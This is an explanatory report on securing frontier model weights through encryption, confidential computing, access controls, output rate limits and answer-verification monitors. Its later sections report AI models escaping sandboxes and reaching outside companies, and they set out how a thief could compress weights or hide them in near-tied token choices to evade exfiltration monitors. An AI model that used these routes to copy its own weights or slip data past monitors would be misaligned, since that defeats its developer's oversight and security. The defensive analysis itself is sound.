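| Transfer | Encrypted with K, then with TLS | Nobody on the network between the two sites |
| Inference server's disk | Encrypted with K | People and programs that the key service allows to unwrap K |
| Inference server's memory | Readable | The serving program, and administrators at Saltmarsh or the hosting firm |

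Encryption at rest protects Saltmarsh from someone who steals a disk, but not from someone with valid credentials. A burglar who takes a disk from the backup site gets C and W, which are useless without M. A criminal who logs in as the engineer in charge of conversion can request K from the key service and receive it. A stronger cipher would not prevent this, because the criminal does not need to break the cipher.

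The key service still gives Saltmarsh some protection against the criminal. Every request for K passes through it, so Saltmarsh can record requests, accept them only from the conversion machine, and raise an alarm when one comes at an odd hour.

The result also depends on which program does the encrypting. Many companies rely on encryption built into their storage system, which decrypts a file for any account with permission to read it. If Saltmarsh did this, such an account could read the weights without separately requesting K, and the storage administrators might be able to read them too. Under either arrangement, Saltmarsh could truthfully tell an auditor that it encrypts its weights at rest.

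Encrypted copies of weights still need guarding, because encryption can make the copying stage of a theft easier. RAND's 2024 report treats the size of frontier weights, which run to terabytes, as an advantage for the defender, because a large copy is easier to notice or prevent. But if Saltmarsh regards its encrypted backups as harmless and lets several contractors handle them, a thief can copy the ciphertext C slowly without attracting attention. The thief then needs to steal only the key K, which is short enough to write on a slip of paper.

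### The 2026 attacks on cryptography

In 2026, AI systems found weaknesses in several cryptographic methods. Most were public-key methods, which companies use for handshakes and signatures, rather than the symmetric ciphers that encrypt the weights.

A weakness in a public-key method can put a transfer at risk. If Saltmarsh's inference server still proved its identity with a 1,024-bit RSA key, an attacker who found a practical way to factor such keys could recover the private key, impersonate the server and receive the transfer. But 1,024-bit RSA offers only about 80 bits of security, and NIST had stopped approving it for new signatures by 2014, so the risk to Saltmarsh would come mainly from old equipment that nobody had updated. Even then, an attacker who had only recorded a TLS 1.3 transfer would normally be unable to read it, because each connection creates a new secret that can't be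 derived from the server's long-term key.

HAWK was a candidate for a new standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's researchers used an AI model to find an attack on it. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports that the attack recovered the key for HAWK-256, a small version meant as a challenge, in about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026), the cryptographer Aumasson explains that the attack is not practical against the larger HAWK-512 but lowers its estimated security from 128 bits to at most 108. No production system used HAWK, so it was not protecting anyone's weights.

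The same research produced an attack on a version of AES-128 shortened from ten rounds to seven. It is 200 to 800 times faster than the earlier attack it builds on, but SC Media notes that it still needs an impractical amount of specially chosen data. Aumasson sees no threat to AES and suggests that the model's failure to find anything stronger may be the more significant result. Even an attack on all 14 rounds of AES-256 that was 800 times faster than brute force would reduce its 256-bit security by less than 10 bits, because 800 is less than 2¹⁰.

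In a more serious warning in December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected methods, but these are probably older public-key methods, because the companies recommended a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

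*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that American agencies said the recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". It also reports that separate research by Anthropic weakened the mathematics behind two of the replacement standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but did not provide a practical way to break them.

Nothing announced in 2026 requires Saltmarsh to change how it stores its weights if it encrypts them with AES-256 and wraps the data key with another AES-256 key. If it wraps the data key with RSA instead, it should plan to rewrap the key with a newer method. It also needs to update the handshakes that protect its transfers.

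NSA (2026) warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. This is less worrying for weights than for medical records, because a model that a thief cannot decrypt for ten years will probably be obsolete by then, although any knowledge of weapons it contains could still be dangerous. Encrypting the weights before sending them over TLS also helps, because an attacker who eventually breaks the TLS handshake gets only the encrypted weights, provided that their key was not sent under the same weak protection.

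NSA also warns that hardware roots of trust, the built-in components on which a device's security depends, may be hard to update during the device's lifetime. TPMs are commonly used as roots of trust, so the technique in point 3 may be the hardest part to replace. The 256-bit figure in that point can still apply after any particular algorithm is replaced.

### Published weights locked by a key

Suppose Saltmarsh puts the encrypted file C on a public website and gives the key K to forty vetted hospitals and insurers. Anyone can then download C, but running the model requires K. Under Commitment 6 of the Code, Saltmarsh's duty to protect the model lasts until the parameters are "publicly available for download". Since the commitment exists to prevent harm from stolen models, the better reading is that the duty continues and now mainly means protecting K. For the same reason, a model published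 only in encrypted form should not count as one of the downloadable models that exempt weaker closed models from the commitment. The Code does not directly address either point.

Relying on encryption is riskier for a published file than for a private one. If the key K leaks from Saltmarsh's own systems, the company can encrypt the weights again with a new key and delete its old copies, but it cannot delete copies that strangers have downloaded. Each of the forty customers must also decrypt the weights to run the model, and any of them could keep a readable copy.

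*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) discusses Deep-Lock, which might encrypt a model's parameters so that only authorised users with the key could modify it. The paper describes such techniques as early-stage and technically demanding. Encrypting each parameter does not by itself protect the weights from a customer who controls the processor, because the processor must use the correct numbers to produce correct answers, and the customer may be able to record them. Hardware that hides the weights from its operator could make recording them harder.

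A locked release works better as a short-term measure than as a permanent control. Saltmarsh could send C to hundreds of servers a week before a launch and release K on the day. Permanent use would rely on forty organisations keeping the same 32 bytes secret for as long as the model is worth stealing. If one of them posts K online, everyone who has downloaded C can read the weights, and Saltmarsh's duty under Commitment 6 would presumably end because the parameters would then be public.

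## Protecting weights while the model runs

A server running a model for customers normally holds the weights unencrypted in memory, where anyone who controls the machine can copy them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by running the model inside a trusted execution environment, which hides the memory even from the machine's owner.

Homomorphic encryption would, in principle, let a server compute on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide, judges the technique too immature for the scale and speed that AI inference needs. In 2024, one such system, THOR, took about ten minutes on a single chip to process 128 tokens with a model of 110 million parameters. Saltmarsh's assistant is more than 4,000 times larger than that model. THOR also encrypts only the user's input and leaves the weights readable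 to the server, so even a faster version would not stop a thief from copying them.

### The protected area on the processor and the accelerator

A trusted execution environment (TEE) on a server's main processor is usually a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is a simulated computer, and the program that runs it, the hypervisor, can normally read all of its memory. To prevent this, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP have the processor encrypt the memory with a key that the hypervisor never has, so an administrator who inspects the memory from outside sees only ciphertext.

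Most of a model's arithmetic happens on separate accelerators, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), so the protection must cover them too. *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing*, from the software company Red Hat, describes a protected region of GPU memory behind hardware firewalls that block the host's operating system and the cloud firm's administrators. The trusted execution environment on the main processor encrypts the weights before they cross the link to the GPU, which decrypts them inside the protected region. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) adds that Nvidia's newer chips also encrypt the traffic between GPUs in the same server.

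Published accounts disagree about whether the weights are encrypted in the GPU's memory. Asad and Grunseid say they are. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) state in *CloakLM* that the hardware controls who may read that memory but leaves its contents unencrypted, because decrypting the weights for every calculation would be too slow. The second account fits Red Hat's description better, and Asad and Grunseid measured speed rather than security. The difference matters only if an attacker can get past the firewalls, for example by probing the chip.

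A large model can fit inside one protected area. Saltmarsh's assistant takes up one terabyte, and each of the B200 GPUs that Asad and Grunseid tested has 183 gigabytes of usable memory. A server with eight of them could hold the weights and have over 400 gigabytes left for customers' requests. Training is harder to protect because it spreads the model over thousands of chips. Jain and colleagues note that the largest protected area Nvidia offers covers one rack, and that the hardware does not encrypt traffic between racks.

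### Attestation and the release of the key

A TEE is useful only if Saltmarsh can tell a real one from an ordinary server that pretends to be one. Attestation provides the evidence. The processor produces a report R and a signature s:

R = (H(code), n, p)

s = Sign(chip's private key, R)

H(code) is a hash of the software that the TEE started with, n is a random number that Saltmarsh's key service chose for this request, and p is a public key that the TEE has just created. The exchange then runs as follows:

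1. The server starts the TEE, and the processor computes H(code) as it loads the software.
2. The TEE asks the key service for K, the key to the weights. The service replies with n, which prevents anyone from reusing an old report.
3. The processor returns R and s, and the GPU returns a signed report of its own.
4. The service checks that the signatures trace back to the chip makers, that n is correct, that the chips' built-in software is up to date, and that H(code) is on Saltmarsh's list of approved programs.
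5. If every check passes, the service encrypts K with p and sends it. Only the TEE has the matching private key, so only the TEE can read K and decrypt the weights.

NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* also describes a key service that releases keys directly into protected memory only after the environment has proved that it is secure.

Attestation identifies a program but does not show that the program is safe. If Saltmarsh approves serving software with a bug that writes weights to a log file, the chip will still correctly confirm that the approved software is running. Attackers may also target the list of approved programs. If one engineer can add to it alone, a criminal who takes over her account can approve a program that copies the weights, and the key service will send K to that program.

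### What the Code and RAND ask for

Point 5 of Appendix 4.2 to the European Commission's Code sets the objective of preventing unauthorised access to parameters during use. The listed measure is "implementing confidential computing as appropriate, using hardware-based, and attested trusted execution environments" (TEEs). "Hardware-based" rules out isolation that depends on software alone, which an administrator could switch off, and "attested" should rule out a TEE whose attestation reports nobody checks. The point does not specify what software may run inside the TEE or whether it must withstand someone with physical access to the machine.

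RAND's 2024 report places confidential computing at Security Level 4 (SL4), the level meant to stop most state-sponsored groups, and sets three conditions for the trusted execution environment (TEE). The TEE must include protections against physical attacks. The key that encrypts the weights must originate inside the TEE and stay there. The TEE must run only signed code that reviewers have already audited, and that code may output only the model's response.

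Read strictly, the second condition rules out the exchange above, because K comes from an outside key service. A developer could meet the condition by having the TEE re-encrypt the weights under a key of its own, but would still need to protect the original key.

The Code no longer sets SL3 as a minimum, but it still includes a measure that RAND reserves for SL4. The two choices are compatible because the Code calls for the measure only "as appropriate". RAND also qualified its recommendation with "when available", because the technology for GPUs was not ready for production in mid-2024 and did not yet protect against physical attacks.

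### Who had deployed it by late 2026

A confidential system can protect the developer's weights, the user's data, or both. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat these as independent aims that need separate designs. To protect the weights, the developer checks the attestation before releasing them, and to protect the user's data, the customer's software checks it before sending a prompt.

The best-known deployments protect user data. Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024, and Meta followed with Private Processing for WhatsApp and Google with Private AI Compute in 2025. Each company promises that its staff cannot read what users send, but that promise does not cover theft of the model weights.

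For weights, the public evidence is mostly of plans and work in progress. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out servers with TEEs. Anthropic and the security company now called Irregular wrote *Confidential Inference Systems*. *AI Security Priorities* reports projects by Microsoft with OpenAI, and by Amazon with Anthropic, to bring confidential computing to production inference. It also notes that Google DeepMind's safety framework specifies the technology for its highest-risk models, but calls the gap between demonstrations and production systems substantial. Jain and colleagues write that most inference still runs without confidential computing because of its effect on response times.

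### The cost in speed

Measurements of that effect vary widely. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025) found that H100 GPUs lost 4–8% of their throughput, the amount of text they process per second. The loss shrank as the GPUs handled more requests together. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) measured larger losses on a single H100, 15% and 17.5% of normal speed. They report these losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide the difference by the slower speed.

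| Test | Chips | Fall in throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues, inference | H100 | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues, inference | One H100 | 15% for a model with 7 billion parameters, 17.5% for one with 30 billion |
| Asad and Grunseid, inference, well configured | B200 | About 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid, inference, standard software | B200 | 30–40% |
| Asad and Grunseid, training | Eight B200s | 10–13% |

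Asad and Grunseid trace much of the variation to software. Each instruction from the main processor to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode because it passes through an encrypted channel. In one experiment, a step of text generation needed 181 separate instructions, and confidential mode lengthened it from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When they bundled the instructions into one, confidential mode lengthened the step only from 2.5 to 2.6 milliseconds.

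Their low figures deserve some caution because they both work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in showing that the technology is cheap, and they did not measure start-up time or traffic between servers. The range matters for a budget. If Saltmarsh serves its customers with 1,000 GPUs, it would need about 31 more to make up for a 3% loss and about 212 more for a 17.5% loss.

### Attacks on the hardware

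In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that recovers secrets from the encrypted memory of recent Intel and AMD server processors. A device placed between the memory and the rest of the machine records the encrypted traffic. The researchers built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment and considered it within a hobbyist's abilities. The attacker needs physical access to the server to install the device.

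TEE.fail exploits a shortcut in how these processors encrypt memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so an observer can recognise repeats and gradually work out secrets. The counter that Saltmarsh uses to encrypt stored files prevents such repeats, but the processors' memory encryption has no equivalent. Battering RAM, another attack from 2025, used a low-cost device to exploit the same weakness on machines with an older type of memory. *TEE Anchor* concludes that a fix requires changes to the processor. Software countermeasures exist, but The Hacker News (2025) reports that they are likely to be expensive. It also reports no evidence that anyone has used TEE.fail outside the laboratory.

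The most serious result for model weights is the theft of the keys that sign attestation reports. A thief could buy a server, extract its signing key at home, and send Saltmarsh's key service a valid report for a TEE that does not exist. The service would reply with K. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that their attack also breaks Nvidia's GPU attestation, which relies on the confidential virtual machine as its anchor.

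AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations for this, because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel took the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). RAND's first condition, however, covers physical attacks, so the affected processors do not meet it on their own.

A guarded building partly makes up for this weakness, as *TEE Anchor* notes of cloud providers' data centres. Point 6 of the Code's appendix covers restricting physical access and inspecting sites for unauthorised devices. Saltmarsh can also set its key service to release K only to specific machines that it knows are in such buildings, which would stop the thief with a server at home. Neither measure helps much against the hosting firm's own technicians, who are among the people a TEE is supposed to keep out.

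Some attacks need no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers extracted a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, which went on sale in 2021, using only software. The processor derives its attestation signing keys from that secret, so an attacker who has it could forge a report that the machine is fully up to date. Saltmarsh could refuse to send weights to that generation of processor, but it would have to learn of such a flaw before a thief used it.

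### Custody rules for weights that leave the building

If a developer locks a published model with one key shared among forty hospitals and insurers, the lock fails if any of them leaks the key. The Weight Custody Manifest, which the confidential computing company OPAQUE released in September 2026, is meant for similar cases, in which a developer's weights run on a customer's machines. It is an open standard for the conditions under which a key service may release a key. Each hospital's server would have to pass attestation, and the key would go straight into the server's trusted execution environment (TEE), so the staff would never see it. The developer could also withdraw access later if the conditions changed.

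There is little evidence so far that the protocol works. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports OPAQUE's claim that it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. The public demonstration runs as one ordinary program, with synthetic attestation evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 checks in the public test suite also use synthetic certificates, and they skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. Passing them shows that the protocol's logic works as written, but a developer would still have to test the actual hardware.

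Pogorelec also points out that a valid signature does not show whether an attacker has stolen the key that made it. This limit matters more on a server the customer owns than in Saltmarsh's own data centre, because a customer who wants to copy the weights can open the server at leisure and buy the necessary equipment for less than the price of a good laptop. The manifest would therefore do more to deter a careless hospital than a determined competitor.

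### Sealed hardware and scrambled memory

For the most valuable models, *AI Security Priorities* proposes replacing general-purpose hardware with a secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and do all the computation on them inside a sealed boundary. The weights would go into a part of memory that the owner can write only once, with no pathway from there to the outside. The device would have no operating system or hypervisor to attack, whereas a TEE depends on dozens of components, and compromising any one of them could expose the weights.

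Nobody has built such a module. The agenda puts the complete device several years away and cites estimates of 18 months to four years for the tamper resistance alone. The goal is to keep the performance loss below 10%. Even a perfect module would not stop a customer from using the model's answers to distill it.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) suggests securing the whole building instead. The design divides the facility into strictly separated parts, connected by devices that let data flow in only one direction. RAND considers it feasible with proven technology and intends it to withstand the most advanced state attackers (SL5). But it allows little connectivity and keeps the software fixed, so Saltmarsh could not use it to run an ordinary commercial service. RAND therefore recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

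CloakLM, Jain and colleagues' system, needs no new hardware. Serving software normally places a model's layers in GPU memory in long, orderly blocks, which makes it easier for a thief who has copied the raw memory to reassemble the model. CloakLM loads the layers in random order, scatters their pieces around the memory, and periodically moves them. It also fills the link to the GPU with dummy traffic to slow copying.

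In the team's tests, an attacker with a copy of the memory tried different orderings of the pieces until the model produced a known correct answer. Without CloakLM, the attack recovered up to 11 gigabytes of a model in about eight hours. With CloakLM, it failed in that time even on models as small as 64 megabytes. The team measured no slowdown in the service.

The tests covered models of 8 to 30 billion parameters and one strategy for reassembling the pieces, so a thief with a cleverer way to match them might do much better. The team tested a second attack, on data moving to the GPU, with a spying device emulated in software. CloakLM also depends on the server's own operating system being trustworthy. An intruder with administrator rights could read the map of where each piece is, so a signatory of the Code could hardly substitute CloakLM alone for point 5. Jain and colleagues present it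 as a complement to confidential computing, meant to make theft harder.

### Whether to make it compulsory

One argument for requiring confidential computing is that it can stop the attackers a developer is most likely to face. An intruder who takes over the host through the internet can read weights from ordinary memory but cannot plug a device into the server, so a trusted execution environment (TEE) can stop them even if it has known physical weaknesses. RAND's interviewees disagreed about much of what SL4 should include, but they overwhelmingly agreed on confidential computing as a next step. On the newest chips, it may now add only a few per cent of overhead to inference. A requirement could also change what chip makers offer, since Intel and AMD have little reason to design against physical attacks while customers buy their processors anyway.

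Opponents can reply that a legal duty would oblige developers to buy chips whose protections researchers have already broken and which can't be repaired without new hardware. A company could pass an audit using attestation reports that a thief can forge. Confidential computing also hides the running program from its owner. Asad and Grunseid found that Nvidia's tools for examining performance turn off in confidential mode, and *AI Security Priorities* lists, among the barriers to deployment, uncertainty about how to investigate an incident without looking inside the TEE. A developer whose cluster mixes several kinds of accelerator may be unable to comply, because one unsupported chip breaks the protection. The cost is also larger for training. If chip time makes up most of the cost of a $200 million training run, a 10% slowdown adds roughly $20 million.

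These objections are strong against a rule that covers every machine or treats a TEE as sufficient by itself, but weaker against requiring TEEs for inference on rented servers, where the slowdown is smallest and outsiders run the host. The phrase "as appropriate" lets the AI Office draw that distinction without amending the Code. The Office could expect Saltmarsh to use attested TEEs on the servers it rents, wherever the chips support them, and to justify any exception in its Model Report. For the training cluster in its own guarded building, Saltmarsh could reasonably argue that tight limits on who can access the weights would protect them better for the same money.

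## Access to the weights inside a developer

Many people and programs at an AI developer legitimately use the weights. At Saltmarsh, researchers load them for experiments, engineers convert them for serving, and the training program saves a new copy every few hours. Encryption does not stop any of them from misusing the weights, because the key service gives them the key. Appendix 4 of the European Commission's Code therefore also lists controls on staff and software.

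### Keeping track of the copies

Appendix 4.2 begins with "accountability over all copies of stored model parameters", through a secure internal registry of every device and location that holds them. There can be many copies because a training program regularly saves its progress in files called checkpoints, so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work. If Saltmarsh trains for 60 days and saves a checkpoint every six hours, it will have 240, and the later ones will be almost as good as the finished model. If a researcher leaves one of those in a forgotten folder, nobody will be monitoring a copy that is worth stealing.

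A registry that relies on people to enter each copy will miss copies made by a thief. It works better if the storage system records copies automatically and another program searches for large files missing from the list. Saltmarsh also has to protect the registry, since an intruder could use it to find the copies.

The next objective is to prevent copying to unmanaged devices, such as personal laptops, which the company's security software does not control. The Code lists access management on every device that stores parameters, with an alert when someone copies them to an unmanaged one. The alert has to be fast, because a connection of ten gigabits a second, which is ordinary inside a data centre, can carry the assistant's one terabyte of parameters in about 13 minutes. If someone reads the alert the next morning, it is too late for Saltmarsh to stop the copying. Holding the copy until a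 second person approves it would be safer, but the appendix does not list that measure.

A technician might also carry the weights out on a portable drive. To guard against this, the Code lists limiting access to data centres and other sensitive areas to staff who need to be there, and regularly inspecting those areas for unauthorised people and devices.

### Permission for people and programs

Appendix 4.3 covers interfaces, the tools through which people and other software use the weights. A signatory explicitly authorises only the people and programs that need access, enforces this with multi-factor authentication, and checks the authorisations at least every six months.

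In a fast-growing company, many people can change jobs in the six months between checks. If 300 people at Saltmarsh have access and ten of them move to other jobs each month, about 60 will have access they no longer need by the next check. A criminal who takes over one of those accounts may go unnoticed, because its owner no longer uses it. Saltmarsh could avoid most of this by linking its access list to its personnel records, so that access ends on the day someone changes jobs.

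A security team should also thoroughly review any software interface that can access the weights, looking for vulnerabilities and possible data leaks. The company can use automated reviews instead if they are at least as strict as the best ones it uses for other sensitive code.

The Code calls an interface "hardened" if the developer has restricted it in this way. Suppose Saltmarsh builds a research tool that accepts a prompt and returns the model's answer with some of its internal calculations. Researchers can use it to study the model but cannot get the weights file from it. An administrator's command line on the same server is not hardened, because it can copy any file. The Code lists limiting the number of people with non-hardened access as a measure, but does not set a maximum. Saltmarsh could more easily justify giving this access to eight administrators than to 80.

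### Employees, contractors and models

Appendix 4.4, on insider threats, lists background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased parameters or to the systems that control that access. It also lists training staff to recognise and report insider threats. A background check can reveal a false CV or a fraud conviction, but not a plan that an employee forms after the check.

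The appendix's definition of insider threats includes "(self-)exfiltration or sabotage carried out by models". A model that writes code and runs experiments at Saltmarsh has an account and permissions, as an engineer does, and might misuse them. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on personnel security, argues that conventional cyber security is needed to defend AI systems against outside attacks but cannot solve the problem of AI insiders. It suggests that protective security specialists and AI experts work on the problem together.

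The Code's main measure against self-exfiltration is a sandbox, an isolated environment such as a virtual machine in which the model's programs run. A model does not normally need to read its own weights file. The serving machines hold the weights and pass the model's commands to the sandbox, so a model would have to escape the sandbox and then bypass the controls on the file to copy itself.

Sandboxes have failed at several leading developers. Besides the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face and the Anthropic model that got into three outside organisations, a Meta model hacked another company during testing, according to a Reuters story cited in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026). There is no public sign that any of these models took its own weights, but a model that can reach another company's servers has found a route by which weights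 could leave. Saltmarsh should therefore not rely on the sandbox alone, and could also deny the model's account permission to read weights files.

### How long it takes to copy the weights

The large size of the weights gives the developer another defence, which the Code lists as "output rate limiting". If the machines that hold the weights can send out only a small amount of data per second, a thief has to spend a long time copying. The time in seconds is:

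t = N·b / (8·c·r)

N is the number of parameters, b the number of bits in each, c the factor by which the thief compresses the file, and r the outbound rate in bytes per second. Dividing by eight converts bits to bytes. For a model with 10¹² parameters of 8 bits each, the results are:

| Compression | At 1 MB per second | At 10 kB per second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6 days | 3.2 years |
| Fourfold | 2.9 days | 9.5 months |
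| Sixteenfold | 17 hours | 72 days |

Saltmarsh's assistant has half as many parameters with twice as many bits each, so the same figures apply. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* explains why the time a theft takes matters. If it takes minutes, it is over before anyone can react. If it takes weeks, security staff have a chance to stop it, and if it takes years, the model may be worthless by the end.

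A strict limit is hard to combine with a busy API. In the earlier example, Saltmarsh sends out ten million answers of about three kilobytes each a day. That averages 347 kB per second, 35 times the stricter limit in the table.

The real traffic is larger because chat services usually send an answer one token at a time, so that users can read it as it appears, and each token is packaged separately. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, estimate that this adds about 200 bytes per token. An answer of 500 words has roughly 670 tokens, so 3 KB of text becomes about 137 KB of traffic. Saltmarsh's internet connection would have to carry about 16 MB per second, enough to move the weights in less than 18 hours. Saltmarsh would do better to apply the limit inside the building, between the machines that hold the weights and the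 ones that package the answers.

It could also compress the answers before they cross that internal boundary. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, study how far such text can be compressed. Common compression software reduces text to about a third of its size. Methods that use a language model to predict the text reach about a tenth, but need more computation. If the model first rewrites its answer more concisely, the result can be about 3% of the original size. Saltmarsh's average would then fall to about 10 kB per second and the theft would take three years, but customers would get the shorter answers.

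In a more extreme experiment, a small model generated ten yes-or-no questions about each problem and a large model answered them, so only ten bits per problem left the large model. The small model then solved between 7% and 72% of the problems that it had first got wrong and larger models could solve, depending on the benchmark. Much of the gain probably came from the small model reworking the problems, because it did nearly as well on most benchmarks, and better on a few, when it answered its own questions.

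Strict limits on outgoing data are much more practical for an unreleased model than for a public one. If 2,000 employees each ask for 50 short answers a day, the answers add up to only about 3.5 kB per second, though staff who use the model to write code all day would need more. That may be one reason why *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) describes an internal model as probably no easier to steal than a public one, and possibly harder.

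### Compressing stolen weights

Developers often serve a model at half or a quarter of its original size by storing each parameter with fewer bits. A thief can compress the model further, because it does not have to run while compressed. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that divides the weights into small groups, replaces each group with the closest match from a short list of typical groups, and then does the same with the remaining errors. After the theft, the thief unpacks the file and repairs some of the damage with further training.

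The team tested this on two small models with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Bits per parameter | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 61.2% |
| | 1.5 | 48.5% |

Brown and colleagues describe their results as 16-fold to 100-fold compression with minimal trade-offs, which is more than the table supports. The smaller model lost little performance at roughly 14-fold compression. The larger one lost 22 points at about 11-fold, though the team repaired it with only a twentieth as much data. They suggest that a model with 70 billion parameters could shrink 160-fold, but they measured only how closely its numbers matched the originals and did not test whether it still worked. A frontier model badly damaged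 by compression may be no more useful to a thief than one that anyone can download.

Even moderate compression makes model weights much faster to steal. The team imagined a thief who has taken over the servers of a model with 1.8 trillion parameters and sends the weights to 200,000 fake accounts, hidden in a tenth of the data the accounts receive. If the accounts receive only text, the theft would take 6,000 days under the team's assumptions, or 188 days with 32-fold compression. If each account also receives one image a day, it would take 118 days without compression and less than four with it. With a 0.1% chance of discovery each day, compression raises the chance of success with text alone from about 0.2% to 83%.

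The team's attempt to make weights harder to compress increased the thief's costs by only 3–10%. A hidden watermark worked better. The team slightly altered some weights in one layer to record when and where the company had made that copy. This took a tenth of a second, and the team could still read the mark after further training. They did not test whether a thief could remove it deliberately. Saltmarsh could use a watermark with the registry to identify which of its copies had leaked, but only once someone found the stolen model.

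### Checking answers for hidden weights

An intruder who hides weights in ordinary answers has to change the answers, and a developer can look for the changes. For each token, a language model calculates the probability of every possible choice and picks one using random numbers. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so another computer with the same model, prompt and seed should pick the same token. *Verifying LLM Inference* proposes that the developer log every request, secretly choose some at random, and check their answers on an isolated server. Checking an answer takes less computing time than producing it, because the server can check all the tokens at once.

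Even servers that no one has tampered with do not always produce the same output. Computers round their results, and the order in which they add numbers can depend on how busy they are, so when two tokens are almost tied, a server may pick either one. An intruder can hide data in these choices. On one model with 30 billion parameters, the method still limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of what the answers could otherwise carry. At that limit, stealing one terabyte would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The method assumes that the intruder cannot alter the logs or the checking server and has no other way to send data out.

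The developer must also decide how many mismatches justify an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, use a running score that rises when suspicious mismatches occur more often than in trusted traffic. They set the alarm so that the chance of any false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs, provided the live traffic resembles the trusted traffic.

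In tests on four models, the monitor raised no false alarms and caught every intruder who did not know the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model. An intruder who knew the seed could restrict the changes to near-ties and was much harder to catch. On one model, the monitor detected none of these leaks within 250 answers, even at the highest rate tested, about 0.03 bits per token.

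At that rate, Saltmarsh's ten million daily answers could carry about 25 megabytes of hidden data, so stealing the assistant's weights would take more than a century. But a thief who already had an encrypted copy of the weights would need only the 256-bit key, which would fit into about 13 answers.

Larger companies send out far more tokens. Cankaya and colleagues consider a cluster of 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second. If every token can hide 0.1 bits, which is roughly what *Verifying LLM Inference* allows, an intruder could send out a terabyte in under three days. This is a worst case, in which every GPU is busy and the intruder controls all the answers. They suggest making servers compute in exactly the same order every time, so that near-ties can no longer hide data. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has published software that does this, supposedly with little loss of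 speed.

### The record of thefts

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and none appears to have come to light in the year since.

A few earlier leaks come close to theft. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online about a week after the company began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024, the head of the French developer Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its older models. Both developers had already shared the weights, so the case of NovelAI, a small company that sells AI-generated stories and images, looks more like theft. Intruders broke into its code repositories in October 2022, and the files that then circulated online included its image models. The company confirmed the break-in and the loss of software. The report's finding is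 therefore safest if limited to leading developers.

Insiders have stolen other AI secrets. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to trial evidence summarised in China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). While at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded his own company. He downloaded the files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned.

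A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that a judge threw out part of the conviction in August. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge upheld the trade-secret conviction but found too little evidence that Ding had intentionally worked with the Chinese government. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

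The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", yet it went on for almost a year at a company with a large security staff. According to the 2024 indictment, Ding pasted material into a notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. An alert for copies of particular files could easily miss this. A terabyte of weights is too large to paste into a notes app, so the Code's controls should work better for weights than they would have for Google's documents.

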